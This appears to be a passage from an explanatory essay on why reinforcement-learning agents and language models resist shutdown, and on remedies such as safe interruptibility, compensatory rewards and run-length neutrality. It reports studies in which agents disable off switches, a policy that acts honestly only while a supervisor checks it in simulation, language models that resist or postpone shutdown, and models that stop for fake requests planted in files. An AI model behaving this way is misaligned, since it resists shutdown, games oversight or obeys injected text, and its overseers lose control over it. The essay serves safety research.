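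The robots trained with truncations might delay the power-off too. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) warn that an agent may resist shutdown once deployed even if its training never rewarded resistance. A third group, for which the light came on but no power cut followed, would help to separate a tendency to resist shutdown from a simple attraction to the pad.

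No published experiment appears to have made this comparison with robots. The nearest ones use gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an interruption held the agent in one square for the rest of the episode while it continued to lose 1 point per step. The agent could prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disabled the interruption. According to Thornley and colleagues, agents trained with the A2C algorithm learned to resist the interruption, while those trained with Rainbow allowed it. The two algorithms differ in many ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of how the ending is treated.

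*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in what its agents could observe and do. They were trained with PPO or A2C on 976 small grids and received the number of steps left before shutdown as an input. Each grid had a button that delayed the shutdown, and the extra time could put a more valuable coin within reach. However, the researchers compared reward functions and did not compare terminations with truncations. The Lunar Lander experiment did test both ways of recording a stop, but its stops depended on how the lander flew, and the lander had no separate warning that it could learn to act on.

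## Avoiding shutdown when the agent can foresee it

In the warning-light experiment, a simulated walker gets a sign that a power cut may be coming and has a way to delay it. Most walking robots have neither. An agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, has a reason to avoid a shutdown only if it can predict the shutdown, can affect whether it happens, and expects more reward if it keeps running. Solo-12 could not predict a shutdown from its inputs. The Hopper that threw itself forward at step 300 could predict its deadline but had no way to change it.

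### When avoiding a shutdown is worth the cost

Suppose an agent faces a 50% chance of shutdown and can remove the risk by giving up 5 points. It will earn another 8 points from its task if it keeps running and nothing more if it shuts down. Leaving the risk in place loses 4 points on average, so the agent does better to accept it than to give up 5 points.

At γ = 0.99, adding an alive bonus of 0.1 per step is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 to an agent that would otherwise run indefinitely. Its future is now worth 18, so the risk reduces its return by 9 on average, and the agent does better by giving up 5 in reward to remove the risk.

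In general, avoiding the shutdown pays when

chance of shutdown × value of continuing > cost of avoiding it

In this example, the agent avoids shutdown if the value of continuing exceeds 10, so any bonus above 0.02 per step is enough. Even without a bonus, the agent would avoid shutdown if the task were worth 12 points, or if avoiding shutdown reduced its reward by only 3 points. The discount factor also matters. At γ = 0.9, the same bonus of 0.1 adds only 1 point, and the agent accepts the risk.

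*AI Safety Gridworlds* argues, without mentioning bonuses, that if shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent can gain by preventing it or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. This is the sign rule that Martin and colleagues proved for ideal agents, applied to an off switch.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version, which Thorstad sets out and criticises. It concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with its shutdown button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button press if it prefers what happens without one, or cause the press if it prefers what happens after a shutdown.

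Thorstad objects that this leaves out the request. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, which can change what the agent expects from continuing. Suppose continuing is normally worth 8 points, but −40 if the agent is about to do serious damage. With a 1% chance of damage, continuing is worth about 7.5. If a request raises that chance to 25%, continuing is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 40 = −4, and shutting down is better.

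This works only if the agent understands requests and its reward or goals count the damage. An alive bonus also weakens it. If continuing earned a 10-point bonus, the −4 would become +6, and the agent would again do better to keep running after the request.

### A theorem about most reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known result linking reward to shutdown avoidance. It shows that for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open, and shutdown closes all of them. Alex Turner later argued in an essay that trained systems don't aim for reward.

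"Most" here refers to a count over the ways of shuffling a set of rewards among the states, and the theorem covers any starting set. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the states give rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 per step in some order. Switching off is best in only 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, because dying leads to one frozen screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Few of these reward functions resemble the game's own score.

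The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that observes them fully, and an optimal policy. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, whereas a robot trained at γ = 0.99 gives little weight to anything beyond the next several seconds. Turner and colleagues have related results for every discount factor, but these require symmetries that are hard to find in real environments. They expect their main conclusions to hold in less idealised cases, but leave the proof to later work.

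If an alive bonus adds 1.5 per step to the reward in each of the three states other than shutdown, the number of orders in which shutdown is best falls to zero out of 24.

The main criticism is that counting reward functions doesn't predict what training will produce, an objection Thorstad also made to Krakovna and Kramar's argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example above, replacing the shutdown state with 12 Dreamland states would make 15 states in all, and the highest reward would fall inside Dreamland in 80% of the shuffles.

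If the number of states predicts behaviour, designers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead notice that the Dreamland states are all much alike and treat them much like being switched off, then that number is a poor guide. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than draw one at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost to an agent, also stresses that the theorem covers most reward functions, not all. It says it is an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

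Thorstad's criticism is convincing against forecasts about agents whose goals nobody knows. It applies less to a robot with an alive bonus, because the engineer wrote the reward and can calculate directly how much of it the robot would lose by being shut down.

### Interruptions that a learner can ignore

A learning algorithm doesn't have to account for all the reward that a shutdown would take away. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong look for algorithms whose learning about the task isn't affected by how often people interrupt the agent.

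One example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner still prefers the outdoor work and meant the shutdowns only to keep the robot dry.

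Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the robot's actions with those of another policy, such as one that stops all movement. They call a learner safely interruptible if past interruptions don't keep its own policy from approaching the one that would be best with no further interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presents this as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that let people correct them.

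Two older learning algorithms show what makes the difference. Both store an estimated value for every action in every state, and they update it after each step:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × value of the best action in the next state

Sarsa: target = r + γ × value of the action taken in the next state

Suppose going outside gives no immediate reward and the best action there is worth 10, but half the time a person forces the robot to take an action worth 2. At γ = 0.99, Q-learning always uses 9.9 as its target for going outside. Sarsa uses 9.9 half the time and 1.98 the other half, for an average of 5.94, so it learns a lower value for going outside than Q-learning does.

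Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple modification. They also prove that even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power can be safely interruptible in any deterministic, computable world, so a sufficiently intelligent agent does not necessarily resist shutdown.

Another of their examples shows why a policy that is optimal given the interruptions can be undesirable. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 can stay in a safe state and receive a reward of 0.9 per step, for a discounted return of 1.8, or move to a state where it receives 1 per step. Without interruptions, moving gives a return of 2. If a person interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time and each interruption gives a reward of 0, moving gives a return of at most 1.75. The agent therefore gets the highest return by never entering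 the state where people interrupt it.

The guarantee for Q-learning depends on conditions that a real off switch violates. The learner must keep trying every action in every state, so the interruptions can't succeed every time, although their success rate may approach 100%. Every state must also be reachable from every other, but a robot without power can't reach any other state. If the software records the shutdown as a termination, the robot learns to avoid it as it would a fall.

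Ignoring interruptions also has a price. The warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain, and somebody has to keep fetching it.

### The off-switch gridworld

The off-switch task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests whether learning agents show this difference in practice. An agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal, but if it takes the direct path, it has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends at 100 steps. It can also take a detour over a button that disables this interruption.

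The reward for the task is enough to give the agent an incentive to press the button, even though every step costs a point and nothing in the reward favours survival. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and the button adds 6. The direct path earns 40 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30, while the path over the button always earns 34. Some of that gap comes from the points the agent keeps losing while held. But if an interruption ended the episode after five steps, the direct path would still average only 17.5, because half the attempts would miss the goal.

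A2C, which learned to use the button, learns from the actions its own policy leads to, much as Sarsa does. Rainbow, which ignored the interruptions, is a descendant of Q-learning. Its result depended on a small change the researchers had to make to their code, so that when an interruption overrode a move, Rainbow learned from the move the agent was forced to make and not the one its policy had proposed. If the program had stored the proposed move, Rainbow would have treated the interruption as part of how the warehouse works and would have had a reason to avoid it.

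### Which algorithms learn to avoid an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalizes this with the modified-action MDP. This is a Markov decision process with an added rule that gives the probability of each action actually being carried out, given the state and the whole policy. The rule can describe a person who takes over the controls, a safety filter, a worn motor or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

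A learner can respond to such a rule in two ways. It can steer towards states where the rule restricts it less, for instance by disabling an off switch in advance, or it can shape its policy so that the rule doesn't apply. Langlois and Everitt proved which responses different learning objectives allow. They then trained four algorithms on the off-switch task and on another of the gridworlds. In that one, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but it then moves mostly at random and has trouble reaching its goal.

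| Algorithm | What it uses to value the future | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action in the next state | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action its policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Only the total reward of each attempt | Yes | No |

Earlier researchers had suspected that the difference lay between algorithms that learn from their own policy's behaviour and those, like Q-learning, that can learn from any behaviour. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores the off switch. The difference depends on whether the algorithm's estimate of the future includes the override. Virtual Sarsa's result is slightly less certain than the others, since individual training runs switched back and forth between strategies.

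The last column shows that an algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own control, so it drinks the whisky and plans as if it could still walk straight. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by treating the off switch as an override and the whisky as part of the world, but must decide in advance which is which. The same distinction is needed for a walking robot, which should learn that a hard landing weakens a motor but not that its supervisor tends to stop it near the stairs.

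In another experiment, on supervision, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and it got its choice 90% of the time. Its reward had a flaw that it could exploit in either setting. Before any real attempt, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the attempt if the policy exploited the flaw there. The reward was 2 for an honest real attempt, 3 for an exploitative one, and −3 for an aborted one. In simulation, it was 0 for honesty and 1 for exploitation.

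Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in the reward. Nearly every attempt was aborted, and they averaged about −2.6. Empirical Sarsa agents chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and averaged 0.6. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved honestly in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task, and it averaged 2.7. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest-scoring algorithms are arguably the most desirable, because their agents' behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

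There was no survival reward, and the evolution strategies had no explicit model of the supervisor. They tried many policies and kept the ones that scored well. So "predicting" a stop can just mean that trial and error has fitted the policy to the supervisor's habits.

Langlois and Everitt did not test PPO, which trains most walking robots. PPO estimates value from what followed each action, including any override, so it probably responds to overrides as Empirical Sarsa does. A2C, which works similarly, learned to use the button. An engineer who uses PPO therefore can't count on it to disregard human stops when it learns, and has to handle them another way, such as recording them as truncations.

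### A robot dog directed by a language model

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model directing a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

The experiment met all the conditions for shutdown avoidance. The model could see a person press the shutdown button, could affect what happened next, and had a job to finish, patrolling a room. Palisade Research mentions no survival reward, and the result can be explained without one.

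The language model planned the patrol and issued movement commands, and a separate controller presumably turned those commands into steps. If the controller's makers trained it with an alive bonus, the bonus taught it to keep the robot's feet under its body. The controller did not determine whether the robot obeyed the button, so retraining it without the bonus would not have changed the language model's decisions. Even a perfectly obedient language model would not stop a balance controller from thrashing the robot's legs when somebody lifts it.

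The unfinished patrol is one possible cause. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested thirteen language models, without a robot, in more than 100,000 trials. Several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Thorstad gives the rates for the three most capable models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. When the user asked them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

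Researchers at Google DeepMind suggested instead that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had a task to finish and weren't clearly told which instruction came first. According to Thorstad, the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained how to comply, and also when they said that the shutdown was to replace the model with a more capable system. The second result is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, since being wiped and replaced is about as final as a shutdown can be. In a small replication published by BlueDot, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs under the original instructions and in none of 100 under clarified ones.

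The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. An unfinished task gives the model a reason to continue, and an unclear instruction leaves open whether it should stop anyway. If a model correctly identifies a shutdown request as genuine and still continues, only the unfinished task, of the two, could explain why.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested this case on seven newer models. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and gave each model a way to check whether the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any one set, at 11.7%.

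Some of these failures support the ambiguity explanation. On the set with the highest overall rate, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and few of those models had used the available check. Other failures look like attachment to the task. In recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. The model Kimi K3, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown, then asked to postpone it because a finished repair had not been submitted. Biyani and colleagues caution that such stated reasons don't establish a model's motives.

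Clear authority greatly affected compliance. When Anthropic's Fable 5 had no way to verify requests, its non-compliance rose from 0% to 23% on one set of tasks. But a model that stops readily may also stop for fake requests. When the researchers planted fake shutdown requests in files the models were reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more compliant models, stopped for 26 of 32, while Qwen stopped for none.

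### Paying the agent for what it loses

One proposed remedy is to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it the reward it would otherwise lose. Orseau and Armstrong trace the idea to Armstrong's 2015 proposal for "compensatory rewards". Soares and colleagues used it that year to make a broad class of agents indifferent to a future change in their goals, an approach known as utility indifference.

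In the opening example, the agent with an alive bonus has a future worth 18 points. If it receives 18 points on being shut down, it loses nothing by shutdown and has no reason to give up 5 points to avoid the risk. This works only if the shutdown reward is close enough to 18. With a reward of 6 points, a 50% risk of shutdown still loses the agent 6 points on average, so it gives up 5 to avoid shutdown. With a reward of 30, the agent gains by being shut down, and it would give up 5 points to make shutdown certain. If preventing and causing the shutdown each require giving up 5 points, any reward between 8 and 28 leaves the agent with no reason to do either.

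Recording a human stop as a truncation compensates the agent in a similar way during training, and the Lunar Lander tests are some evidence that omitting this compensation matters. But the amount depends on the critic's estimate, which can be wrong, especially early in training or in states the critic has rarely seen. The tests also don't show whether a compensated agent would stay indifferent to an off switch it had never encountered.

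Designers may also want more than indifference. Thorstad recounts that Soares and colleagues originally asked for agents that would repair a broken shutdown button and make sure people could still use it. An exactly indifferent agent has no incentive to repair the button or to avoid breaking it during its ordinary work.

### Rewards that do not favour longer runs

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent may prefer one ten-step run to another ten-step run that collects less, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a five-step one. In the opening example, giving up 5 points to avoid shutdown would leave the agent with fewer points in a run of any given length, so it has no reason to do this.

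Cullen and colleagues trained agents for this in the small grids where a button delays shutdown and coins have different values. Their reward, called DReST, divides the value of the coins the agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. It then shrinks the reward each time the agent repeats a length it has chosen recently. If each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, an agent that has chosen the same length eight times earns 43% of the full reward for choosing it a ninth time. The agent does best by mixing short and long runs and collecting as much as it can in each.

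They scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality is highest when all the available lengths are equally likely:

neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible run lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of that length. According to Thorstad, agents trained with DReST scored near the maximum on both measures.

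Thorstad argues that neutrality about run length sacrifices a lot of reward. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a longer run offers ten. An ordinary agent takes the longer run. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5 coins, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because it collects everything available in each length. Raising the longer run's reward to 1,000 coins would not change how often the neutral agent chose it. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

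How much the lost coins matter depends on how the agent could have run longer. If it could do so only by delaying a shutdown that a person has decided on, the training is meant to make it give up the extra coins. If running longer is harmless, giving them up is a real loss. For example, a delivery robot with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to return to its charger.

The difficulty is greater for a walking robot, because a fall also ends the run early. Rewards that were neutral about every kind of ending would train the robot to fall early in some of its attempts. If the robot were instead compensated for every ending, falling would lose it no reward. Either remedy therefore has to apply only to shutdown, which means the training software has to distinguish shutdowns from falls and the robot needs practice with both. The grid experiments didn't test this, because their agents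 couldn't fall.
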